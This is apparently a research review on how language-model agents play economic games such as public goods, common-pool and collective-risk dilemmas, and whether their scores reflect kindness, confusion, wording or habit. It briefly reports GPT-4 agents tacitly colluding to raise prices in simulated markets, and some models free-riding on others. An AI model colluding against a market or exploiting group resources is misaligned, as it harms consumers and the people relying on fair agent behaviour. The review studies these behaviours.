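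Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also makes you better off. With commitment, you act on a principle even though you expect to be worse off for it. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have picked. "The small one," says the first, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. A person who chooses the small apple may want it or may only be polite, and the choice alone does not show which.

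A weight on other players' payoffs is a reasonable model of sympathy but often a poor model of commitment. Someone who contributes a fair share because it is fair may not be calculating how much each token benefits the other players. Commitment can also lead an agent towards the Nash equilibrium, for example if it keeps its tokens because it is committed to following a prompt that tells it to.

There is also a good case for revealed preference, which does not rely on what agents say about themselves. This is an advantage with language models, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer. The method also works much better with several choices than with one. Assuming that an agent has a stable *w* and understands the game, its *w* is below 0.375 if it keeps its tokens in public goods. If it also leaves the common pool alone, its *w* is above 0.26.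 Together, the two choices give a fairly precise estimate of *w*, even though their labels seem to contradict each other.

These economists also don't have to believe that people are selfish. Ken Binmore, a game theorist who defends the approach, argues that if a player knowingly cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the numbers in the table were not its real utilities. He and Sen disagree about what preferences are, but neither view justifies inferring a selfish motive from a score in one game.

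### Instructions and skill

An agent may play near the Nash equilibrium because it is following instructions about what to maximise. *CoopEval* told its agents to aim for the highest total points, and Yao and colleagues told the short-sighted bidders in their auction to maximise their payoff for one round.

*Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats play near the Nash equilibrium as good performance. In its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, ten copies of a model play eight games. In one, a public goods game, each player has 20 tokens per round, contributions are doubled, and all ten players share the result equally. The prompt tells each player to "maximize your total token count". A model that contributes nothing scores 100, and one that contributes everything scores 0.

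On GAMA-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Pro got a perfect 100, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model got 19.6. But ten players who contribute nothing keep their 20 tokens each, and ten who contribute everything earn 40 each. The best possible result, where nobody contributes, would therefore be the worst possible on a scale like Kumar and colleagues'. The scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model can find the best way to reach the goal in its prompt, but it is misleading if someone reads the score as a measure of general ability or a low score as a sign of kindness.

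Huang and colleagues do find signs that skill matters. When they asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its score rose by 14.9 points in the public goods game and by 78.5 in the diner's dilemma, where people split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-3.5 also contributed about as much as usual when contributions returned nothing to anybody, so its usual contributions are weak evidence of generosity. When the researchers gave it the role of a "selfish and greedy assistant", it did worse in almost every game, apparently because it could not work out which strategy was selfish.

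The equilibrium isn't always the skilful choice, though. In another GAMA-Bench game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, which earns the benchmark's top score. But in the human experiments that Huang and colleagues cite, people pick about 36 on average, so the winning number is about 24 and someone who picks 0 will usually lose. Picking 0 shows that a player knows the theory, and perhaps that it expects the others to know it too, but not that it is selfish.

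*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) separates skill from cooperation by having each firm choose both how much to produce and how much to invest in reducing its own costs. As in the quantity game that Yao and colleagues used, the price depends on the firms' total output. GPT-4 agents made good decisions against programs that always played the Nash equilibrium and against programs that gave a best response to recent market results, which Deshpande and Jacobson count as competence. When GPT-4 agents faced each other, they produced less than the Nash quantity, and the price rose in some cases to at least double the Nash level, which the researchers call tacit collusion.

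They argue that the agents did not cut output by mistake, partly because the same agents came much closer to the optimum in their investment decisions. The same comparison could help explain near-Nash play. An agent that produces the Nash quantity but invests badly may have arrived at that quantity by luck or habit. Since GPT-4's play depended on its opponent, researchers who test a model only against copies of itself could not tell how it would play against other opponents.

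Skill alone also doesn't explain which models defect. The 25 models tested in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* scored fairly similarly on coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing which company made a model helped predict its cooperation more than knowing its size or reasoning ability.

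### Reasoning models that stop contributing

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might play closer to the Nash equilibrium because they are better at finding it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models are worse at cooperating.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each. In every round, each agent first joined one of two groups. Only one group let its members spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each group's contributions grew by 60%, and its members shared the total equally. The prompt gave the rules and the payoff formula but set no goal.

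| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

Llama contributed 94% of its tokens, slightly more than people had in the experiment that inspired the game. The five reasoning models and settings ranged from 27% to 63%, with an average of 48%. The word "free-riders" in the paper's subtitle fits only some of them. At low and medium effort, o3-mini usually gave about half its tokens each round. It contributed more at higher reasoning effort, the opposite of what the title suggests, but the high-effort version had only one run, as did o1-preview. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between thinking models and others.

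In its written explanation, one o1-mini agent noted that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens and concluded that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". It expected the others to give, so pessimism about them was not its stated reason for giving nothing. It also assumed that it should maximise its own payoff, although the prompt had not said so. That might reflect indifference to the other agents, or it might equally be because the prompt called the situation a "public goods game", a name that appears in many textbooks beside the solution for selfish players.

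Llama's explanation is similar. It gave 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This main argument is mistaken, because a contributor gets back only 0.23 for each token if all seven agents are in one group. Llama also hoped to influence rewards and punishments, which could make contributing worthwhile. Going by these two explanations alone, both models wanted a high payoff for themselves, but only the free-rider got the arithmetic right.

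Cooperating in this game also requires a lot of concern for others. With all seven agents in one group, an agent loses 0.77 by contributing a token and the other six gain 1.37 in total, so it contributes for their sake only if its *w* is above 0.56. An agent that valued each of the others half as much as itself would still free-ride.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of group. Llama's agents joined the group with rewards and punishments in almost every round, while o1-mini's joined it in only 28% of rounds. Even a selfish agent may have reason to contribute in that group, because it loses 3 tokens for each token another agent spends on punishing it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested Llama and o1-mini with changed parameters and a prompt written as a story. Both models behaved much as before, so the exact wording probably doesn't fully explain their behavior.

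### Wording that invites the textbook answer

For other models, wording matters a lot. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

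The researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the same stories. Across 14 models, Nash play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points, while welfare-maximising play, which gives the highest total payoff, fell by 10.6 points. Welfare-maximising play fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 models and three others, barely changed in several models, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. The situation was the same with and without the numbers, so a change in the models' values is unlikely to explain these results. The numbers may have made the scenario look like a game theory exercise, although they could also have cleared up some doubt about what the story meant.

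When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the Nash equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. This result is harder to interpret because removing a story about autonomous weapons also removes the people the weapons might kill. An agent that cares about people but not about points in a table would behave the same way.

Comparing the benchmark's results across games also helps distinguish selfishness from distrust, because a selfish agent that trusts its partner will cooperate in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often pairs of copies reached the highest total payoff in each game.

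| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Fits an agent that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | Concerned for others and fairly trusting |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | Often concerned for others, but distrustful |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | Mostly selfish, but trusting |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | Selfish and distrustful |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both average 63% over all six games but seem to fail for nearly opposite reasons, which the average doesn't show. The last column is only a guess, because the stories differ from game to game and a model may choose the cautious option in a frightening story regardless of its view of its partner.

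The names of the actions can also affect how an agent plays. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models from 2024 play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the actions named "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the models had to answer immediately, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, and Llama 3 8B almost always defected. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved the larger models most or all of the way to the Nash equilibrium. With neutral action names, the larger models also stopped cooperating in every round.

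Of the four models, Llama 3 8B played closest to the Nash equilibrium in the famous game, but evidently not because it is good at finding equilibria in general. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral names, it came close to an equilibrium in only 8%, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 72B.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined what happens inside this model as it processes the prompt. Through about the first three quarters of its layers, the intermediate results favour defecting. They then shift to a 95% probability of cooperating, which the final layer reduces to 39%. By fixing the strength of one internal signal at one layer, the researchers could move the choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. The model's defection in this game thus depended on a late correction, and a slightly weaker correction would have made it look cooperative.

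*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people. Teo's general explanation is that models retrieve the standard solution to a well-known game from their training data, whereas people fall short of it because they have to work it out with limited memory and attention. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In one of the studies, models moved closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game as their reasoning improved.

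But the review includes evidence against this explanation. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the standard solution to that game is to defect. Training data contains many stories about cooperation as well as solutions to exercises, and a prompt could elicit either. Teo still suggests two useful tests. Researchers could give a model at least five versions of the same game in different words, since a memorized answer should change more with the wording. They could also invent games and search the large public training datasets beforehand to check that they contain no solution.

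### Measures that separate the causes

The different explanations predict different reactions to a change in the experiment.

| Why the agent plays near the equilibrium | What should change its play |
|---|---|
| It gives the others little weight | Making it cheaper to help them |
| It expects the others not to cooperate | Telling it that they already have |
| It is following an instruction | Removing the instruction or setting a different goal |
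| It recognises a textbook game | New names, a new story or unfamiliar payoffs |
| It has a habit that happens to match | Moving the equilibrium to a different action |

Skill is missing from the table because it is compatible with several of these explanations. Researchers can test it separately by asking the agent to calculate payoffs and best responses.

The simplest way to learn what an agent expects the other players to do is to ask it. Asking people may change the choice they make next, and experimenters often pay for accurate predictions so that participants take the question seriously. With language models, a researcher can more easily avoid influencing the choice by asking one copy for its choice and another, with the same prompt, for its prediction. The researcher can then compare the prediction with what the copies did.

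Another method doesn't require predictions. In 2001, the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr had 44 students play a public goods game once, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token in the pool paid 0.4 to each member. The students first chose a contribution, then filled in a table with the amount they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group contributed according to the table, and the other three contributed the amount they had first chosen, so both answers could cost real money.

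About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. The table is needed to distinguish the two types because someone who gives nothing in a normal public goods game could be either. A conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others will also give little or nothing.

These results also conflict with the simple model with a constant *w*. Under that model, a player in this game with *w* above 0.5 would give everything and one with a lower *w* would give nothing, regardless of what the others did, but half the students did neither. They seem to have cared about fairness or returning a favour, which is closer to Sen's idea of commitment.

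Among the studies above, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* comes closest to this for language models. It measures how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated or defected. But those figures come from repeated games, where a model may return a favour to get another one. It would be easy to run the 2001 experiment on a model, and a researcher could start a fresh copy for every row of the table so that no answer influences the next.

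If the other player has no decision to make, an agent's expectations about that player can't affect what it does. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes the best-known test of this kind, the dictator game, in which one player decides how many of its points to give to another. In the usual version, the recipient gets one point for each point given, so an agent gives only if its *w* is above 1. The agent with *w* = 0.3 would give nothing, even though it leaves the common pool untouched.

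Psychologists have a finer measure, the test of social value orientation. In a widely used version from 2011 by Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf, a person makes six choices about dividing money with a stranger, and the average division gives an angle that places them on a scale from competitive to altruistic. In one item, the person can move from 100 for themselves and 50 for the stranger to 85 each. They give up 15 and the stranger gains 35, which is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.43.

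Even this test is too coarse for the games in the 41-model study. Except where helping doesn't reduce its own payoff, an agent needs a *w* of at least 0.41 to help on any of the six items. Agents with *w* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.3 would therefore make the same choices on all six items and both count as individualists, but the first would empty its share of the common pool and the second would take nothing.

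To predict play in these games, a researcher would have to offer the agent ways to help that require giving up fewer tokens. If an agent is willing to give up 3 tokens, but not 3.5, so that another player gets 10, its *w* is between 0.3 and 0.35, and it should leave the common pool alone and keep its tokens in the public goods game. If it does something else, the cause is probably something other than how much it cares about the others' payoffs.

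## Why an agent may play near the efficient outcome

An agent that gives its tokens to a group pool may care about the other players, but it may also have misunderstood the payoffs or be acting out of habit. GPT-3.5, for example, kept contributing even when the pool returned nothing to any player. Economists had the same trouble telling these explanations apart in people decades ago, and some of their methods also work for language models.

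### Kindness or confusion

In a public goods game, the equilibrium is to give nothing, so every error looks like generosity. Likewise, every error in the common pool means taking less than the equilibrium amount, which is the maximum. A model that picked a number from 0 to 10 at random would take 5 tokens on average. The larger models in the 41-model study took 4.1 to 5.3, so their averages alone can't rule out guessing.

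In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to measure how much of people's giving is a mistake. Students played ten rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed each round so that nobody could build a reputation. Each student had 60 tokens per round. A token earned one cent if the student kept it, or half a cent for each of the five members if it went into a shared pool.

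Forty students played this standard game. Another forty made the same decisions, but their pay depended on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 for the lowest. The five payments always added up to $4, so cooperation could not increase the group's total pay, and giving nothing still earned a player the most. Andreoni reasoned that anyone who gave under these rules was probably confused. A third set of forty students saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, to test whether the information alone changed what people did.

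| Condition | Share of tokens given, round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds | Students giving something, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 56% | 27% | 44% | 72% |
| Ranks shown, ordinary pay | 46% | 9% | 23% | 57% |
| Pay by rank | 33% | 5% | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni counted the 26% who gave when paid by rank as confused, and the further 31% who gave when they saw their ranks but weren't paid by them as kind. The rest of the 72% who gave could be either. By this count, kindness explains between 43% and 67% of the decisions to give. The split is less clear when counting tokens instead of people, because about 28% of the giving is confusion, 23% is kindness, and nearly half could be either.

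The method also misclassifies some players. One student whose pay depended on rank switched halfway through to giving everything, to "give others a chance", and was counted as confused.

Confusion accounted for 81% of the decisions to give in the first round but only 14% in the tenth. A language model in a one-shot game plays only a first round, so its decision to give may also reflect confusion.

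A more direct method is to replace the other players with computers, so that a contribution benefits nobody else. Houser and Kurzban used this method in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002). *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), found that people divide into the same types with computers as with humans. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half the players are conditional cooperators even with computers, when they fill in the contribution table from the 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr. A researcher who gives that table to a language model should therefore do so twice, the second time with partners whose points go to nobody.

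*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) repeated the comparison with 616 people at a Swiss university. Before playing with humans, each person played one round with three computers that chose at random. The instructions made clear that no other participant would gain or lose from the decision. Even so, 82% gave something, and the average contribution was 41% of their money. With humans, contributions began at about 47%.

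The next nine rounds tested why contributions decline. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups whose members saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups whose members saw only what the others gave. If people gave less because their partners disappointed them, contributions should have fallen more in the second set of groups, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that people were mainly learning how the payoffs work. Only a quarter of the participants knew that a player's most profitable choice doesn't depend on what the others give. When asked about their motive, 54% said they wanted to make as much money for themselves as possible.

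But the same data are also evidence that confusion is not the whole explanation. Of the 153 people who answered the question about payoffs correctly, 105 had given money to the computers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) defend social preferences as an explanation for cooperation in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They made participants pass a quiz before playing, and found that people gave significantly more to humans than to computers. They suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) support the same explanation in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*. They told some participants which strategies maximise a player's own income and which maximise the group's, and found no significant effect on contributions.

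*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) objects that 74% of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment still got the 2016 study's question about payoffs wrong after passing the quiz. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) adds that the experiment had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions, so it can't show that the quiz removed the confusion.

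Neither side has explained away the other's best evidence. People give more when a human benefits, but they still give a good deal when nobody does. The suggestion about norms is the most useful for understanding language models, because it describes a player who understands the payoffs and gives because giving is the norm in that situation, not out of kindness.

### A game in which giving can be pointless

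*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which Trung-Kiet Huynh and colleagues published in October 2026, tests for such a habit in five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A company might plausibly use models like these to run many agents at once. The versions of Qwen3 and Grok were without explicit reasoning. The study includes 3,950 games, with ten for each combination of models and conditions. Ten games are enough to tell a contribution of 0 from one of 20, but not to settle small differences.

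The game is the original collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and each gives 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If they give less than 120 units in total, there is a probability *p* that they lose whatever they have left. Huynh and colleagues varied *p* from 0 to 1.

If nobody gives, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*). If everyone gives a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. The two are equal at *p* = ½. Below that, the group does best if nobody gives, and this is also the only equilibrium. A selfish agent and one that wants the highest total for the group should then both aim for a pool of zero, and a distance score is uninformative because its two reference points coincide. Above ½, the group does best if the pool reaches exactly 120. Huynh and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium as long as no player gives more than 40*p*. At a risk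 of 90%, one player could give up to 36, but at 50% only the equal split meets this condition.

Giving is a dominated action when the risk is zero, and also when the pool is already full or can no longer reach the target. The money goes to nobody, so neither kindness nor fear of loss gives an agent a reason to contribute. Testing models in these situations serves the same purpose as pairing people with computer partners in experiments, and it doesn't require telling the model anything odd about who it is playing with.

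In the first set of games, all six players were copies of one model. The table shows how much each player gave over the whole game, out of 40 units.

| Model | Given at zero risk | Given at positive risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the attainable payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 to 21.6 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
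| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7 to 20.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0 to 18.9 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6 to 39.9 | 100% | 80% |

At every positive risk, all the models except Grok gave about the fair share. At zero risk, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, and the others gave about as much as usual. Human groups in the original experiment did respond to the risk. None reached the target at 10% risk, and about half did at 90%.

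Gemini gave 2 units in almost every round, whatever the risk. Someone who tested it only at 90% risk would have seen perfect cooperation. At 10% risk, the same rule left each player with 20 units when they could have expected 36. The 41-model study would need a risk below 10% to run the same test, because its target requires smaller contributions.

Grok reached the target as reliably as Gemini, but its groups got there after about seven rounds and each player then gave another 13 units, like the small models in the 41-model study that gave far too much. Qwen3 gave slightly too little. Its players gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then, in 95% of cases, nothing in the tenth, so the pool almost always ended just short of the target. At a risk of 90%, they gave 18.4 units on average. With 20 as the optimum and 0 as the equilibrium, their distance score was 0.08, well within the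 near-Pareto range, but they lost 89% of what they could have earned.

### Caution, wording and the even split

The loss figures assume that players care only about their average payoff. A cautious player might prefer a certain 20 to a gamble on 40, and Huynh and colleagues work out how cautious it would have to be. Economists often describe caution with a coefficient γ, which is 0 for someone who cares only about the average. A player with γ below 1 prefers the certain 20 if

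γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.1, the lowest positive risk in the study, this requires γ to be at least 0.85. Such a player would choose a certain 20 units over a 90% chance of 40, and would do the same at every higher risk. Caution this strong would produce exactly what GPT-5.6 Luna did. Caution can't explain the other four models, because at zero risk the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40.

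An agent may play near the efficient outcome because of the prompt's wording. The standard prompt doesn't state the player's goal, but it calls the pool a "climate account" and says that the group's contributions "must" reach the target. A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to reach the target regardless of the risk. Huynh and colleagues therefore replaced the loaded words with neutral ones, and in a further version added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

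| Units given | Neutral wording, zero risk | Goal stated, zero risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, neutral wording changed little, but stating a goal almost stopped Claude and Gemini from giving. They could evidently work out that giving was useless. Without a stated goal, they seem to have given the fair share because the instructions didn't say what to aim for. Once the risk rose to 10%, both gave the fair share again, as a very cautious player would. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

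The added sentence both states a goal and makes it selfish. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing and didn't test a goal for the group. A model trying to maximize the total for all six players should also give nothing at zero risk, so instructing it to do that would show whether the goal had to be selfish or just clear.

Confusion of the kind Andreoni measured does not explain three of the models' play well. In separate calls that did not affect the game, the researchers asked the models whether giving 2 every round and reaching the target would earn more on average than giving nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. Their answers changed with the risk, but the players who answered these questions gave almost the same amount at 10% risk (20.1 units) as at 90% (20.3). Qwen3 always answered that giving nothing would earn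 more, yet still gave 18 units.

This gap between answers and play is weaker evidence than the giving at zero risk, because a very cautious agent could know which plan earns more on average and still choose the other one. The question also compares two complete outcomes, whereas a player in the game has to guess how the others will respond. People, like models, can also give the same amount when the stakes change. In the experiments in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people did not give significantly more when the return on a contribution rose, and only 2.8% of participants in the first experiment said they hadn't fully understood the task.

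Huynh and colleagues suggest that the even split may be a focal point, an answer that stands out enough for players to choose it without any agreement. Their standard prompt contains two hints at this split, including the statement that 120 is an average of 2 per player per round. Removing both hints did not make any model give less. Gemini still gave exactly 2, which it could calculate by dividing the target by the number of players and rounds. Qwen3's contributions rose from about 18 units to almost 35, so the hints had apparently been holding them down. Without the hints, Qwen3 reached the target every time, but its players earned only half as much as before because they gave too much.

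Gemini may simply have been picking the middle option, because players can give only 0, 2 or 4 and the fair share is 2. A model that always picked the middle number would play exactly as Gemini did in these games. A target of 180, which would require an average of 3 per round, could show whether Gemini was aiming for the fair share or picking the middle option.

### Partners who don't play along

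Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models respond to different partners by placing one model with five scripted players that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. They found the exact best response by checking all 59,049 sequences of moves the model could make.

The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, each time by giving exactly 20, the fair share. Giving the fair share was a best response in 300 of the games, and the models did so in 62% of those. In the other 700, the only best response was to give nothing in any round, which no model ever did.

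That is a harsh standard, because the models did not know that their partners followed a script. It is sensible to give something in the first round to see what the others do, but doing so already rules out a perfect game. Contributions made after the outcome was settled are better evidence. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave at most 1.1 units per game after that point. Qwen3 gave 12.1 after its partners had put the target out of reach by refusing to give, and 8.1 after generous partners had already met it. Grok gave 11.1 and 16.2 in the same two situations.

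Some of this waste could come from bad arithmetic, since the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total. But a model can work out the total. In the games among copies of Claude, players gave nothing in the last round 89% of the time when the pool was already full, and only 12% of the time when it was not.

So at least some of the models adjust this habit to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what it gave, while the risk explained almost none. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 20 units with partners who gave their fair share, but only 4.5 with partners who gave twice that, so it could receive either of the 41-model study's labels depending on its partners.

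Groups can also miss the target when models with different fixed habits play together. In 1,500 further games, two models shared the six seats. Gemini always reached the target when it played with copies of itself, but when Qwen3 took one of the six seats, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3 skipped the last payment, and the Gemini players had given only enough to reach the target with it. Groups of five Claude or five Grok players alongside one Qwen3 player reached the target in all 30 games, because they gave more than their share. With a single Grok player and five copies of Qwen3, the group still succeeded in 25 of 30 games, because Grok's extra giving, which was wasted among its own copies, helped cover the shortfall.

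All the players in a game face the same pool and the same risk, so whoever gives less ends up with more. Grok gave more and earned less than every other model it shared a game with. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that tended to copy higher earners. In a population of six, all in one game, copying favoured Qwen3. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each model were equally likely. In a population of 30, with the players for each game drawn at random, copying favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The favoured model can change if one of the models is not available to copy.

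## Whether game scores reveal a stable trait and predict teamwork

Kumar and colleagues conclude that "cooperative disposition" is a measurable property of a language model, separate from its general ability. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, so even a precise score in one game is not enough to establish one. A model that cooperates more than others in one game should also do so in other games and when the instructions are reworded. To help someone choose a model for a team, the score should also predict how well a team of such agents works.

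### Across games and wordings

Kumar and colleagues used a regression to relate the distance score in 89,475 simulations to the game, the prompt, and the model's size and family. Together, these factors account for 48% of the variation in the score. In the table, a minus sign means that play was closer to the group optimum, and an effect is "credible" if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Difference | Effect on the distance score |
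|---|---|
| Weakest-link instead of collective risk | −0.52 |
| A model ten times as large | −0.058 |
| A prompt to consider what the others are thinking | −0.035 |
| A thinking model instead of an ordinary one | No credible effect |
| Typical distance of a model family from the average | 0.08 either way |

The game affects how close play comes to the optimum far more than the model does. The largest model has over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but by this estimate the difference in size brings its play only 0.12 closer to the optimum. Switching from collective risk to weakest-link has more than four times as large an effect.

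If the models have a stable trait, they should keep roughly the same order from one game to the next, even when scores differ greatly between games. Good students, likewise, do better on most exam questions, though some questions are harder than others. The six models whose average choices Kumar and colleagues describe did not keep their order, since the three small ones came first in weakest-link and last in the common pool. This suggests that a single trait doesn't explain their choices, though six models are too few to settle the question for all 41.

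In their analysis of teamwork, Kumar and colleagues give each model six separate scores, which they call its "cooperative profile". This is a weaker claim than saying each model has one general cooperative trait, and a more plausible one. A model could reliably avoid depleting a shared pool and just as reliably hold back when its payoff depends on the least willing player. Someone choosing a model would then have to know which of the six tendencies the team's work requires.

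Small changes in wording seem to have little effect on the scores. Rewording the prompts changed the average score by 0.003, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.010. But the rewording was mild, such as changing "Now make your decision" to "Please make your decision now" or calling some games "activities". In other studies, bigger changes, such as stating a goal or adding payoffs to a story, greatly altered how some models played. The average change could also be close to zero because some models' scores rose while others fell.

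### Teams that write scientific reports

To find out whether the game scores predict teamwork, Kumar and colleagues had copies of each model carry out small research projects. Each project had four teams of two or three agents. One team described a dataset, another built a statistical model of it, a third evaluated that model, and the last wrote a report. All the teams except the report writers could run Python code. The teams could read each other's files, send messages, and ask another team to redo its work. The projects covered four tasks, all with synthetic data, so the researchers knew what a good report should contain. The ecology report, for example, should give the right number of species and mention an abrupt change in the ecosystem.

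Each team shared a single budget of $0.50 to $10. Agents received a warning to be brief when 30% was left and an instruction to finish at once when 15% was left. If the money ran out, the report could remain incomplete. The researchers also varied how much of the budget the agents could see. They sampled 3,473 combinations of model and conditions in 17,388 runs.

The shared budget makes this work resemble the common-pool game, but it was probably seldom scarce. Reading a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $0.0005, and writing a thousand cost $0.003. At the median usage of 131,000 tokens read and 30,000 written, a run would cost about 15 cents. The smallest budget was 50 cents, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than that. In an earlier version of the analysis, covering 34 of the models, budget size had no credible effect on the reports. Most teams could apparently use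 as much as they wanted without depriving the others, so a model that empties a common pool had little opportunity to do the same damage here.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated every report from 1 to 5 for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Quality covers methods and presentation, so a report with wrong findings can still score well on it. A Google model also rated a subset of the reports, and the two models' ratings correlated at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. Two human experts rated 50 reports, and GPT-5.4-mini's ratings differed from theirs by about three quarters of a point on average. Errors of that size matter less across thousands of reports, unless GPT-5.4-mini's ratings favour the style of certain models. Accuracy averaged only 0.255 on the converted scale, or about 2 out of 5,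 so most of the reports missed much of what was in the data.

### Eighteen associations

A second regression relates the three ratings to each model's average behaviour in the six games. Each number in the table is the predicted change in a rating, on the 0-to-1 scale, for a model that is one standard deviation higher on the corresponding behaviour and otherwise the same.

| Behaviour in the game | Cooperative direction | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
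|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: effort | More | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | Fewer | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (not credible) |
| Common pool with sanctions: tokens taken | Fewer | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: tokens given to the group | More | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Collective risk: tokens given | Depends on the amount | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
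| O-ring: units withdrawn | Depends on the amount | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

The cooperative direction is clear in the first four games. Of their twelve coefficients, four link cooperation to better reports, seven link it to worse ones, and one is not credible either way. Accuracy and quality each have two positive and two negative coefficients, while completeness has three negative coefficients and the one that is not credible.

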